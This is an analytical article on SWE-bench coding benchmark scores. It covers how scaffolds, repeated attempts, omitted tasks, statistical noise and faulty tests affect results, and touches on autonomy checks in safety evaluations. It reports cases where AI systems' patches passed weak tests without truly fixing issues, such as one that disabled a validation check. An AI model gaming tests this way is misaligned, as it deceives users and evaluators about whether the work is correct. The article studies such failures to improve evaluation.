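Cosine instead changed the model itself, training Genie on records of how engineers find information and make decisions. At first Genie was poor at recovering from errors, because published code mostly works and so Genie's training data contained few mistakes. Cosine then had Genie attempt tasks with known solutions, and trained the next version on how to get from each wrong answer to the right one. Cosine credits this training for much of the result. But Genie also had its own loop of planning, searching, writing and running code, and Cosine gives no score for ordinary GPT-4o in that loop, so there is no way to tell how much the training added.

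### Several attempts and longer reasoning

Making several attempts and submitting the most promising one also raised scores. *Satori-SWE* lists a 32-billion-parameter model called SWE-Gym that scored 20.6% on Verified with one attempt and 32.0% when it chose among 16. The gains shrink as attempts are added. Another model in the same table, Llama3-SWE-RL, reached 37.0% with 80 attempts, 40.0% with 160 and 41.0% with 500.

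How much this adds depends on how well the system can recognise a good patch. Many early systems asked a general model such as Claude to choose a patch. All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands, later trained a separate model to do this. In 2025 the company reported that its score rose from 60.6% with one attempt to 66.4% with five. Those gains are useful but much smaller than those from replacing the single prompt.

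The last change was to train models to reason at length before they answer. OpenAI's o1 and o3 work this way, as does R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 is a good test of this training because it shares a base model with DeepSeek-V3, which did not go through the same reasoning training. In Agentless, R1 scored 7.2 points higher than V3, and o1 scored 9.2 points higher than GPT-4o. Agentless may understate the benefit because its fixed pipeline leaves the model few decisions to reason about. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat both R1 and o1 in the same pipeline without first writing out long chains of reasoning, so a model could reach about 50% without this kind of training.

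Longer reasoning makes models slower and more expensive to run. Stanford HAI's annual survey of AI, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), reports that o1 costs nearly six times as much as GPT-4o and is 30 times slower.

The published scores don't show that reasoning alone produced the jump to 71.7%. Stanford HAI's chart of leading results on Verified names a scaffold or an agent for the other entries, but only the model for o3. The same chart lists an agent that Weights & Biases built on o1, which ran five attempts and cross-checked them, at 64.6%. By early 2025, this scaffold had brought the earlier reasoning model to within about seven points of o3.

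### The AI Index's 4.4% and 71.7%

The best-known summary of the year's progress comes from the same survey. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), the web page for the relevant chapter, gives a success rate on SWE-bench of 4.4% in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024. It doesn't specify the set of tasks for either number. Because the best score in the original paper was 1.96%, a reader might suspect that the 4.4% is a mistake or that the comparison mixes two sets.

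The full chapter attributes the 71.7% to o3 on Verified and mentions that its charts use Verified scores. For the 4.4%, it refers only to the best-performing model on SWE-bench at the end of 2023.

The 4.4% is almost certainly Claude 2's score on Verified. *UTBoost* (2025) reproduces the Verified leaderboard, which lists Claude 2 with keyword search at 4.40%. The same system scored 1.96% on the full set and 3.00% on Lite, and Claude 2 scored 4.8% on the full set when it was given the right files. None of these other scores rounds to 4.4%.

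Someone must have calculated Claude 2's score on the 500 tasks in Verified retrospectively, because Verified did not exist until August 2024. This is legitimate, and it makes the comparison fairer than its wording suggests, because both scores are on the same tasks. None of the 67.3-point rise comes from a change in the task set.

The common alternative, comparing 1.96% with 71.7%, mixes scores from different test sets. It overstates the rise slightly in percentage points (69.7 instead of 67.3) but greatly as a multiple (37-fold instead of about 16-fold on Verified alone).

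A different weakness of the AI Index comparison is that it starts from Claude 2, which had one prompt and could not run code. The version of GPT-4 that SWE-agent used was already available in November 2023, and it resolved 22.4% of Verified in that scaffold. If someone had built SWE-agent a few months earlier, the best score at the end of 2023 would have been about 22%, and the rise over the following year about 49 points. So at least 18 of the 67 points reflect people learning how to use a model that already existed. The true share is probably higher, because scaffolds kept improving after SWE-agent.

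Both figures are valid. The rise from 4.4% is real for a company that wanted its bugs fixed, because it had nothing like SWE-agent in 2023. A starting point nearer 22% is better for measuring how quickly the models themselves improved.

"In a year" also slightly understates the time between the two results, which are about 14 months apart. Jimenez and colleagues published theirs in October 2023, and OpenAI announced o3 in late December 2024. At that point, OpenAI had opened o3 only to safety researchers.

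### The gain on each set

The same improvement looks larger on Verified than on the full set. Amazon's agent is the clearest example because AWS reports both scores before and after the redesign. Its score rose by 5.9 percentage points on the full set and 13.2 on Verified, but the relative gains were much closer, at 43% and 51%.

Several other systems also have scores on both sets:

| System | Full set | Verified | Verified score divided by full-set score |
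|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 with keyword search | 1.96% | 4.4% | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 with keyword search | 1.31% | 2.8% | 2.1 |
| SWE-agent with GPT-4 | 12.47% | 22.4% | 1.8 |
| Amazon Q Developer agent, May version | 13.82% | 25.6% | 1.9 |
| Amazon Q Developer agent, redesigned | 19.75% | 38.8% | 2.0 |

The ratio stayed close to two while the scores grew more than tenfold, so GPT-4o's ratio of 2.1 with Agentless was typical of systems at the time.

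For the gain over the whole period, Claude 2 with keyword search can serve as the starting point on all three sets:

| Set | Claude 2, October 2023 | Best score dated to 2024 | Gain in points | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 1.96% | 30.08% (Genie, August) | 28.1 | 15 |
| Lite | 3.00% | 50.67% (Genie, August) | 47.7 | 17 |
| Verified | 4.40% | 71.7% (o3, December) | 67.3 | 16 |

The multiples are close partly by coincidence, because the scores for the full set and Lite come from August, while the Verified score comes from a stronger model four months later. On Lite, Stanford HAI's chart shows a best score of 55% by early 2025, which would make the gain 52 points. Few scores are on record for the full set, because developers had largely stopped reporting them. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), a study of the 212 systems entered on the leaderboards, covers only Lite and Verified.

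At the end of 2024, the best published scores were 30.08% on the full set, by Genie, and 71.7% on Verified, by o3. The gap of more than 40 points reflects both the choice of tasks and the difference between the two systems, and these effects can't be separated because OpenAI published no full-set score for o3. The ratios above widen the earlier estimate of about 35% for o3 on the full set to a range of 32% to 40%, a gain of 30 to 38 points since Claude 2. The true figure could well be higher, because the ratio of Verified to full-set scores tends to shrink as Verified scores approach 100% and the full set has more room to rise.

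## When two scores can be compared

In August 2025 OpenAI announced that its new model GPT-5 had resolved 74.9% of SWE-bench Verified. In September it released GPT-5-Codex, a version with extra training for programming, which scored 74.5%. Comparing these scores directly would wrongly suggest that the extra training did slight harm, because OpenAI had changed the list of tasks in between. In the September comparison, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5 Codex designed for bug fixes and code generation*, GPT-5 itself scored 72.8%, so the newer model was 1.7 points ahead. That gap is smaller than the 2.1-point difference between GPT-5's own two scores.

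### Tasks left out of the count

GPT-5's 74.9% covers only 477 of the 500 tasks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), the solutions to the other 23 did not reliably pass on the company's infrastructure. OpenAI had good reason to drop these tasks, since a model could fail them even with a correct fix. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* says the company used the same fixed subset of 477 for all its runs. The 74.9% is therefore comparable with the 69.1% that OpenAI gave for o3 in the same announcement, but not with a score on all 500.

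The omission can shift the score in either direction. GPT-5 resolved about 357 tasks:

$$0.749 \times 477 \approx 357.3, \qquad \frac{357.3}{500} \approx 71.5\%, \qquad \frac{357.3+23}{500} \approx 76.1\%$$

The score on the full 500 is 71.5% if the missing tasks all count as failures and 76.1% if they all count as successes. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) says the company had since fixed the problem and now reported on all 500. GPT-5's new score of 72.8% means it solved 364 of the 500 tasks, only about seven more than before. If the restored tasks were as easy for GPT-5 as the others, it would have solved about 17 of them. Either they are harder or the September runs went a little worse for some other reason.

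The shorter list may also explain o3's score of 71.7% from December 2024, which doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 500 but does match 342 out of 477. The match is weak evidence, because about half of all scores with one decimal place can come from 477 tasks, and OpenAI says it used the 477 tasks "historically" without giving a starting date. If o3 was tested on those 477 tasks and would have failed the other 23, its score on the full 500 would have been 68.4%.

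Omissions like these were common. Epoch AI runs 484 tasks and excludes 16, typically because a test needs network access or the old code clashes with the packages it depends on. It lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, as tested on 489 tasks, and notes that later Anthropic releases used all 500. Epoch AI also checked the effect of its own omissions and found that leaving out the 16 tasks would move GPT-5 mini's score on the SWE-bench leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. The omissions can change a score by at most 3.2 points, which would require a model to solve every other task and none of the 16, but at least one earlier run had solved 11 of them.

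A difference of a point or two is small compared with a rise from 4% to 70%, but it matters a lot when companies claim the lead by less than that. OpenAI at least named its 23 missing tasks, so anyone with task-by-task results for another model can rescore that model on the same 477 tasks.

### The same model with more help

Changes to the scaffold usually have larger effects, as with GPT-4's eightfold rise in 2024. Brand and Denain report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.3%, and 70.2% with a custom scaffold. Missing tasks can't explain that gap. Even if only the higher score left out 11 tasks, and the model would have failed them all, it would still have resolved 68.7% of the 500.

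DeepSeek reported 57.6% for the May 2025 version of its R1 model using the Agentless scaffold, while Brand and Denain measured 33% with their own tools. They found that some models often failed to call those tools correctly, and each such failure made the model fail the task. A developer may have trained its model for one scaffold but not another, so an outside test may partly measure how familiar the model is with the tools.

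Prompts can differ even between models in the same chart. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short prompt that stressed checking its solutions thoroughly, and says the same prompt did not help o3. This is a reasonable way to compare the two at their best, and OpenAI disclosed it. But comparing GPT-5's score with a rival model's may not be fair if nobody looked for a prompt that suited the rival.

Extra attempts can also raise a score without a better model. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab built CodeMonkeys, a system that uses more computation on each task by generating many candidate patches and selecting one. It scored 57.4% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had scored 49.0% in Anthropic's two-tool agent. The lab then applied its selection method to patches from several leading systems and reached 66.2%, more than any of those systems alone. A customer willing to pay for the extra computation might benefit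 from it, but Brand and Denain recommend watching the score from a single run.

Even when each model gets a single attempt, its score can depend on its reasoning effort setting and on how much text the scaffold allows before cutting it off. Epoch AI sets its limit at two million tokens, not counting text the model has already processed, and has seen models reach it only in unusual cases, such as getting stuck in a loop. A tighter limit would penalise models that work slowly. A fair comparison therefore has to report the effort setting and the limit, or at least the cost.

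### One agent for every model

The simplest way to make scores comparable is to run every model in the same scaffold. SWE-bench's maintainers do this with mini-SWE-agent, which gives a model a command line and little else. According to the SWE-bench website, the maintainers do not tune this scaffold for higher scores.

In a February 2026 run, Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 76.8%, about 20 tasks fewer than the 80.9% Anthropic had reported for the same model. The programmer Simon Willison points out that using one prompt for every model is important for fairness, but means the results don't reflect the quality of each company's own scaffold and prompts. He also noticed that the run didn't include GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's best coding model at the time, perhaps because outside developers could not yet run it. A common-agent leaderboard ranks only the models its maintainers have run, which may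 not include the best one available.

Whether 76.8% or 80.9% is the more useful score depends on the reader's purpose. A company choosing a product wants to know how well the model works with the tools it comes with. Someone studying progress in the models themselves is better served by the common agent, provided it stays the same. But agents can change between versions. Version 1 of mini-SWE-agent extracts commands from the model's text, while version 2 has the model issue them through a formal tool interface, and the maintainers warn that scores from the two may not be comparable. Epoch AI rebuilt its own scaffold in February 2026, which raised scores significantly. It then retested key models and removed the older results from its main graph, where the effect of the new scaffold would otherwise have looked like an improvement in the models.

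Using the same agent for every model can also favour some models over others. Princeton University's HAL team runs the *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaderboard, which uses 50 of the 500 tasks and two scaffolds, SWE-agent and a general-purpose agent. Most models appear twice, apparently once with each. GPT-4.1 scored 44% and 2%, and DeepSeek V3 scored 24% and 10%, so the two models swap places when the scaffold changes. OpenAI's o3 scored 46% in a run that cost $483 and zero in one that cost $586. Since o3 can solve nearly half the tasks, the zero must be due to the set-up.

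### A percentage of the human baseline

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says performance on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60% in 2024 to "close to 100%" in 2025. The report's chart expresses each year's best result as a percentage of a human baseline, so these are not resolved rates, and 100% means only that a model matched the baseline. The same passage says models were still below the baseline on this benchmark, and the report's timeline gives resolved rates of about 76% for GPT-5.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in late 2025.

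The 60% for 2024 is also hard to reconcile with the previous edition, which gave that year's resolved rate as 71.7%. If 71.7% were 60% of the baseline, the baseline would be about 120% of the tasks. The chart may instead have used Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 49.0% for 2024 and Claude Opus 4.5's 80.9% for 2025, which are 60% and 99% of a baseline of about 82%. Even if this guess is wrong, the numbers on this scale cannot continue the series that runs from 4.4% to 71.7%.

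### How much chance can move a score

Suppose two systems did run the same tasks under the same conditions. Their scores would still depend on which tasks happened to be in the benchmark. If the tasks are a random sample of a larger supply of similar ones, the usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, where *p* is the share resolved and *n* the number of tasks:

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

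About 95% of the time, the score will fall within two standard errors of the rate the system would achieve on the whole supply.

| Score | Tasks | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 500 | 1.8 points | ±3.5 points |
| 97% | 500 | 0.8 points | ±1.5 points |
| 25% | 71 | 5.1 points | ±10 points |
| 72% | 50 | 6.3 points | ±12 points |
| 50% | 45 | 7.5 points | ±15 points |

These margins are for one score taken alone. When two systems attempt the same tasks, the ones that both solve or both fail cancel out, and only the disagreements matter. If one system alone solves *b* tasks and the other alone solves *c*, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

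$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

OpenHands and Anthropic's two-tool agent had different results on 100 tasks, of which one agent solved 60 and the other solved 40. The standard error of the difference between their scores is therefore 2.0 points. It would have been 3.2 if each had worked on a separate set of 500 tasks. The more precise calculation requires results for each task, so a company that publishes only a total makes its claim harder to check.

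Near the top of the scale, both the margins of error and the gaps between models shrink. Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran three leading models in mini-SWE-agent, and by September 2026 they had scored 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%. First and second place are three tasks apart. The leader's case is strongest if it solved every task the runner-up solved and three more. Even then, coin tosses would give all three of those tasks to the same model one time in four, so the order of these models is close to meaningless.

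Repeating a run deals with only part of the uncertainty. A model may solve a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday, and averaging several runs smooths that out. It does nothing about the choice of tasks. If *p*ᵢ is the chance of solving task *i*, and each task gets *k* runs, the variance (the square of the standard error) is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\text{variance of } p_i + \frac{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}{k}\right]$$

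More runs reduce only the second term, the variance between runs on the same tasks. If a model always solves some tasks and always fails the rest, this term is zero and repeating the run is pointless. For someone who cares only about the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the first term, the variance from the choice of tasks, drops out, and more runs reduce all the uncertainty that remains.

A model's score can vary considerably between runs by chance. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54% and 68% in two runs on the same 50 tasks of Mini, and one run cost nearly twice as much as the other. Pigott (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, ran seven models five times each on 100 larger engineering tasks, and the difference between the top two scores, 67.3% and 63.7%, was still not statistically significant.

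### Tasks from the same project

The formulas above assume that results on different tasks are independent. This is doubtful for Verified, where nearly half the tasks come from Django. Tasks from one project share code, conventions and a style of testing, so a model that works well with Django's code will tend to do better on all the Django tasks.

Faults can cluster in tasks from the same project. Of the 23 tasks that OpenAI left out, seven come from matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, and only two from Django. If the faults had occurred at random, about 11 of the 23 would have come from Django.

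Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the standard error by

$$\sqrt{1+\rho\left(\frac{\sum n_j^2}{n}-1\right)}$$

Here *n*ⱼ is the number of tasks from project *j*, and ρ is the correlation between results on two tasks from the same project. The fraction is about 130 for Verified, mostly because so many of its tasks come from Django, so even a slight correlation has a large effect. For a score of 80%, a ρ of 0.01 raises the standard error from 1.8 to 2.7 points, and a ρ of 0.05 raises it to 4.9. These values of ρ are illustrative, but the true value is unlikely to be zero.

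The correction matters most when someone uses the score to predict success on other projects. The 500 tasks come from only 12 projects, and Django supplies far more of them than any other. The correction matters less when comparing two systems, because if Django tasks are easy for both, the advantage cancels out. But a system that is unusually good at Django could lead the whole benchmark while being no better than its rival on the other projects.

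### Fifty tasks instead of five hundred

Mini exists because runs are expensive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with high reasoning effort leads the Mini leaderboard at 72%, and its run cost $464, or more than $9 a task. One run of Claude Opus 4.1 cost $1,600. At those rates, a run on all of Verified would cost about $4,600 with Sonnet 4.5 and $16,000 with Opus 4.1, though the HAL team's figures ignore the discounts that providers give for text a model has already processed.

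The saving comes with a loss of precision. Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% without the high setting, which is two tasks fewer, a difference too small to show whether the extra reasoning helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's best score on Mini, 54%, is also consistent with its 62.3% on Verified, because the two are little more than one standard error apart.

A small subset of tasks can still rank systems in roughly the right order. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) studied 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. When the scaffold changed, small subsets predicted agents' actual scores less accurately, but their predictions of the ranking remained stable. So a subset may be enough to choose between two agents whose scores are far apart, but it is a poor basis for stating what percentage of Verified either would resolve.

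### Tasks whose fix spans several files

A small slice can reveal weaknesses that the overall score hides. In 71 of Verified's tasks the developer's fix changed more than one file. Ganhotra (2025), in *Do SWE-Agents Solve Multi-File Issues Like Humans?*, compared ten leading systems on these tasks at the start of 2025. Five of them illustrate the range:

| System | All 500 tasks | 71 multi-file tasks |
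|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer agent | 55.0% | 21.1% |
| OpenHands | 53.0% | 25.4% |
| Agentless with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.8% | 18.3% |
| Anthropic's two-tool agent | 49.0% | 11.3% |
| Composio SWE-Kit | 48.6% | 8.5% |

Every system did far worse on the multi-file tasks, but these make up only 14% of the benchmark, so a system could fail all of them and still score 86%. The overall scores of OpenHands and Composio's agent differ by 4.4 points, but OpenHands solved 18 multi-file tasks and Composio's agent solved 6. Even if they had no solved tasks in common, chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about one time in 44. This figure overstates the evidence for a real difference a little, because these are the best and worst of ten systems on multi-file tasks. OpenHands' three-task lead over Amazon's agent could easily be due to chance.

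It is less clear that the slice measures skill at coordinating changes across files. Of the 71 tasks, 29 were solved by at least one of the ten systems, and Ganhotra found that 20 of those had a successful patch that changed only one file. In one scikit-learn task, the developers edited two files, but four systems passed the tests by changing the same third file instead. The number of files reflects how the developers chose to fix the problem, and another fix may be simpler.

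Counting the files in the systems' own patches would not help much either. One OpenHands patch contained 31 files, but nearly all were left over from a small documentation site the agent had built to test its work. Only someone who maintains the code could judge how good the single-file patches are. Ganhotra suspects that many would need substantial changes before a project accepted them, though he allows that some may be better than the human fix.

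### The 45 hardest tasks in safety decisions

Anthropic has used the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that reviewers expected to take more than an hour as a check on autonomy in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models. The cards report tests run under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which bases the safeguards a model needs on its capabilities. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* includes an extensive set of these tests. The score on the 45 longer tasks suits this purpose better than the overall score because success on the shorter tasks is little evidence of whether a model could carry out long projects alone.

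With only 45 tasks, however, chance can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Suppose a company decides to study a model more closely if it solves more than half of them, or at least 23. A model that would solve 40% of such tasks in the long run has about a one-in-twelve chance of reaching 23 in a single run, and a model that would solve 60% has about the same chance of falling short. Averaging several runs reduces the effect of chance, but the result still depends on which 45 tasks are in the slice.

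Faulty tasks bias the score downward. If nine of the 45 had tests that no reasonable patch could pass, a model able to solve 60% of the sound tasks would solve about 22, or 48% of the total, and stay below the threshold. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified because of the same concern.

A plain scaffold and one attempt work well for comparing models on a leaderboard. But to show in a safety test that a model lacks a dangerous ability, a company needs to give the model a generous budget and the best scaffold and prompt the company can find.

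### Tasks chosen because systems fail them

Unlike many "hard" subsets, the multi-file slice and the 45 hard tasks were selected using the developers' fix or the reviewers' estimate, not any AI system's results. Selecting tasks because current systems cannot solve them biases any comparison between those systems and others.

A hard set made from one system's failures always favours systems that had no part in the selection, which are usually newer. For example, two equally good systems might each have a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. If someone runs the first system once and makes a hard set from its roughly 50 failures, its score on that set is zero by construction. The second system scores about 50%, which looks like a large improvement, but the first would also score about 50% if it ran again. The effect is usually smaller with real tasks because they vary in difficulty.

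Brand and Denain found 85 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that none of five leading submissions had solved. All five would score zero on a benchmark made up of only those tasks, so a sixth system could not score lower than them.

Selecting tasks that models fail also selects broken tasks, because a task that no correct patch can pass looks like a very hard one. Brand and Denain examined 40 of the 85 and judged 14 (35%) invalid, compared with their estimate of 5 to 10% for Verified as a whole. OpenAI later audited the 27.6% of Verified that models often failed and found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of the tasks it examined. A very low score on such a subset may therefore be due more to flawed tests than to the systems' limitations.

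Newer benchmarks involve the same choice. Pigott selected the 100 tasks in ExpertCrowd-SWE because they were difficult for current frontier models. This spreads out the scores, with the best of the seven models 35 points above the worst. Pigott also checked before release that each reference solution earns full marks and the untouched code earns none. But the top score of 67.3% partly reflects the difficulty Pigott selected for, so comparing it with a score on Verified doesn't show how much models still have to improve.

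Ndzomga's method partly avoids the problem. It tests new agents only on tasks of intermediate difficulty, judged by how often earlier agents solved them. This excludes tasks that every agent fails, including many of the impossible ones, and tasks that every agent solves, which can't separate one agent from another. The resulting percentage is useful only for ranking agents.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that when results will be quoted as percentages and part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest, leaderboards should publish a second score for that part and a record of what reviewers removed. Readers can then compare the two scores to see whether a system's lead depends on the doubtful tasks.

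## Errors in the tests that mark the answers

Over-strict tests lower a system's score by failing correct patches, and weak tests raise it by passing wrong or incomplete ones. Verified contains both kinds of test, so a score can be roughly accurate even when the tests give the wrong result for many patches.

Let *c* be the share of tasks for which a system writes a correct patch, *r* the share of correct patches that the tests reject, and *a* the share of wrong patches that they accept. Then

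$$\text{score} = c(1-r) + (1-c)a$$

Suppose the tests reject 10% of correct patches and accept 10% of wrong ones. A system that truly solves half the tasks still scores 50%, with 45 points from correct patches and 5 from wrong ones. A system that solves 20% of the tasks scores 26%, which overstates its ability, and one that solves 80% scores 74%, which understates it.

A leaderboard doesn't show which patches are correct, so nobody can calculate *r* and *a* from it. Researchers have to look for correct patches among those that failed the tests, or for wrong ones among those that passed.

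### Correct patches that fail

The most thorough human check for over-strict tests in Verified is in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the post in which the company gave up the benchmark it had helped create. OpenAI ran o3 on the tasks 64 times and selected the 138 that it did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers independently examined each one, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) faulty.

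Of the 82 faulty tasks, 49 have what OpenAI calls "narrow" tests, which require implementation details that the issue leaves open. Another 26 have "wide" tests, which check for behaviour that the issue never mentions. A correct patch can fail either kind. The other seven tasks have assorted faults.

One narrow test is in pylint-4551, a task from a program that checks Python code for mistakes. A user wanted pylint's diagram tool to read type hints, which are notes in the code that state what type of value a variable holds. The developers' fix introduced a function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it by that name, which appears nowhere in the issue. If a patch does the same job with a function of another name, the test file won't load and every test in it fails. The benchmark's original scripts were meant to remove such tasks, but this one passed both those scripts and a review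 by three people in 2024.

The wide test is in sympy-18199. This task concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function that solves equations in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. A user reported that it sometimes misses zero as a solution. The developers fixed this and two other reported problems in one pull request, and their tests cover all three, but the task gives the system only the report about zero. OpenAI found that models often fixed that problem correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

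### The noise ceiling

If no honest attempt can pass the 82 faulty tasks, and every other task is sound, the best possible score is

$$\frac{500-82}{500} = 83.6\%$$

This is the noise ceiling, the highest score an able system could earn without luck or prior knowledge.

Both assumptions are slightly inaccurate. OpenAI describes the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, so a patch could still pass some of them by happening to use the right name. If correct patches passed a quarter of the faulty tasks by luck, the ceiling would be 87.7%. The ceiling could also be lower than 83.6%, because OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently, and some of these may have over-strict tests that o3 happened to satisfy. So 83.6% is a rough estimate, and the best scores of 2026 are well above it.

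*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the 59.4% figure comes from a selected subset of hard tasks and does not apply to the whole benchmark. Applying it to all 500 tasks would give 297 faulty ones, more than three times as many as the engineers found.

### Why Epoch AI's estimate was lower

Eight months before OpenAI's audit, Brand and Denain estimated for Epoch AI that 5 to 10% of Verified's tasks (25 to 50) were faulty. They had inspected 40 unsolved tasks and judged 35% of them invalid. Applying that rate to every task that none of the five leading submissions had solved gave about 6% of Verified. Applying it also to the tasks that only one or two of the five had solved gave 10%.

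Dividing the higher estimate of 50 faulty tasks by the 35% fault rate gives about 143 suspect tasks, close to the 138 that OpenAI audited. The two teams therefore suspected about the same number of tasks, and they differ mainly over how many of those are faulty, 35% or 59%. With samples of 40 and 138, chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about one time in 200.

Lenient marking doesn't explain it either. Brand and Denain say they were deliberately very strict because they wanted an upper bound. For example, they marked one task as invalid because the issue mentioned only negative hours, while the tests also covered negative minutes. OpenAI's engineers might well have accepted that task.

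The figures more likely differ because OpenAI examined each task more thoroughly. It had at least six engineers on every task, and each additional reader is another chance to notice that a test imports a name the issue never gives. The second team's check kept the extra reports from simply adding false alarms. OpenAI could also watch models write the described fix and still fail the tests, which exposes faults that are hard to spot by reading. OpenAI's figure is better supported, but it counts faults only among tasks that gave o3 trouble, so it provides little evidence about the rest.

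### Loosening the tests

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two AI models to assess all 500 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each read the issue and the tests, but not the reference patch, and judged whether every reasonable fix would pass. A task counted as over-strict only if both models judged that some reasonable fix would fail. On 206 tasks where earlier evidence had largely settled the answer, the pair flagged 89% of the over-strict tasks and 4% of the sound ones.

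They flagged 117 tasks in Verified, or 23%. The flags are concentrated in the harder work:

| Estimated time for the fix | Tasks | Flagged as over-strict |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 13% |
| 15 minutes to an hour | 261 | 25% |
| Over an hour | 45 | 58% |

The 30 leading submissions resolved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others. A system that solved all 383 unflagged tasks and matched their average on the flagged ones would score about 84%. This is close to the ceiling from OpenAI's audit, which used a different method.

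The judges might just have flagged difficult tasks, so a low success rate doesn't prove that the failed patches were correct. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged tests and marked the old patches again. They kept a loosened test only if the unfixed code still failed it and the reference patch and previously successful patches still passed it. Of 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests, 1,331 (61%) now passed.

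In pylint-4661, a user asks the program to stop storing data in a hidden folder in the home directory and to follow a common standard instead. The issue names the folder that the standard prescribes. The developers chose a different folder, meant for temporary files, and the test accepts only that one, so a programmer who did exactly what the user asked would fail. All 30 leading submissions failed this task but passed the loosened version.

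But the loosened pylint test would also accept some folders that make no sense. This is the weakness of the method, since loosening any test lets more patches pass. To see how much of the 61% came from this, Aggarwal and Hu made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches on those tasks then passed. Most of these patches came from five tasks. Aggarwal and Hu inspected a few from each, and in four of the five tasks the patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one.

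If every newly passing patch were correct, each of the 30 systems would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, with a median of 45, or 9 percentage points. The researchers call this an upper bound. Subtracting the control group's 29% from the 61% roughly corrects for the weakening effect and leaves about 23 tasks per system, or a little under 5 points. The over-strict tests in Verified probably lowered the leading systems' scores by an amount between those two estimates.

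### Wrong patches that pass

The reviewers who selected the problems in SWE-bench Verified looked mainly for tests that might reject correct patches, so weak tests, which accept wrong patches, were more likely to get in. One example is sympy-22714. When a user switched off automatic simplification, sympy refused to create an ordinary point and wrongly reported that it had imaginary coordinates. The developers corrected the check that caused the error. A system called CodeStory instead disabled the check whenever simplification was off, so sympy would also accept points that do have imaginary coordinates. This patch passed the hidden tests.

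In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 passing patches from three systems on SWE-bench Verified. They first ran all of each project's tests, including those that the benchmark skips, and found that 68 of the patches (7.8%) had broken something. One patch changed how Django encodes session data in an older format, and Django's own decoder for that format could no longer read the result.

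For the second step, they built a tool that uses a language model to write tests on which the system's patch and the reference patch behave differently. The tool produced such tests for 29.6% of the passing patches. Different behaviour may be harmless, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51 because the issue did not specify what should happen.

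Combining the two steps, the study estimated that 11% of passing patches were wrong, which had inflated the three systems' scores by an average of 6.4 points. This estimate counts only the patches that were judged wrong with confidence. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the share would be about 31% and the inflation 18 points. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the issues, and better tests would not remove it.

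*UTBoost* took a similar approach, using GPT-4o to add test cases and comparing each patch with the reference. In one task from seaborn, a charting library, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data. The original test used data with gaps in both columns. One system's patch passed that test but stopped with an error when only one column had a gap. The researchers found weak tests like this in 26 of Verified's tasks, and 92 of the 584 patches that had passed the original tests for those tasks failed the stronger ones.

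They also found a fault in the marking program, which reads test results from a text log. When a test's name and result were on separate lines, the program could record a line of description instead of the name. This corrupted the lists of tests for 271 of the 500 tasks. Most patches still got the right mark, but 79 wrong ones passed because of the fault. With both corrections, 169 patches from 45 systems no longer passed, an average drop of less than one percentage point per system.

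*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found far more wrong patches by trying to defeat the tests. Its method first adds tests for code near the fix that the existing tests never ran. A model then writes plausible patches that contain a deliberate mistake but still pass, and the method adds further tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading systems, and the top score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, the researchers attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes.

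The earliest of these studies relied on reading alone. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) compared the developers' fixes with 251 passing patches that SWE-agent, using GPT-4, produced on the full set. Three of the researchers did this independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged that 78 patches (31%) passed only because the tests were weak: 32 were incorrect, 37 were incomplete, and 9 changed the wrong files or functions. On Verified, they judged 14 of the same system's 112 passing patches incorrect and 11 incomplete.

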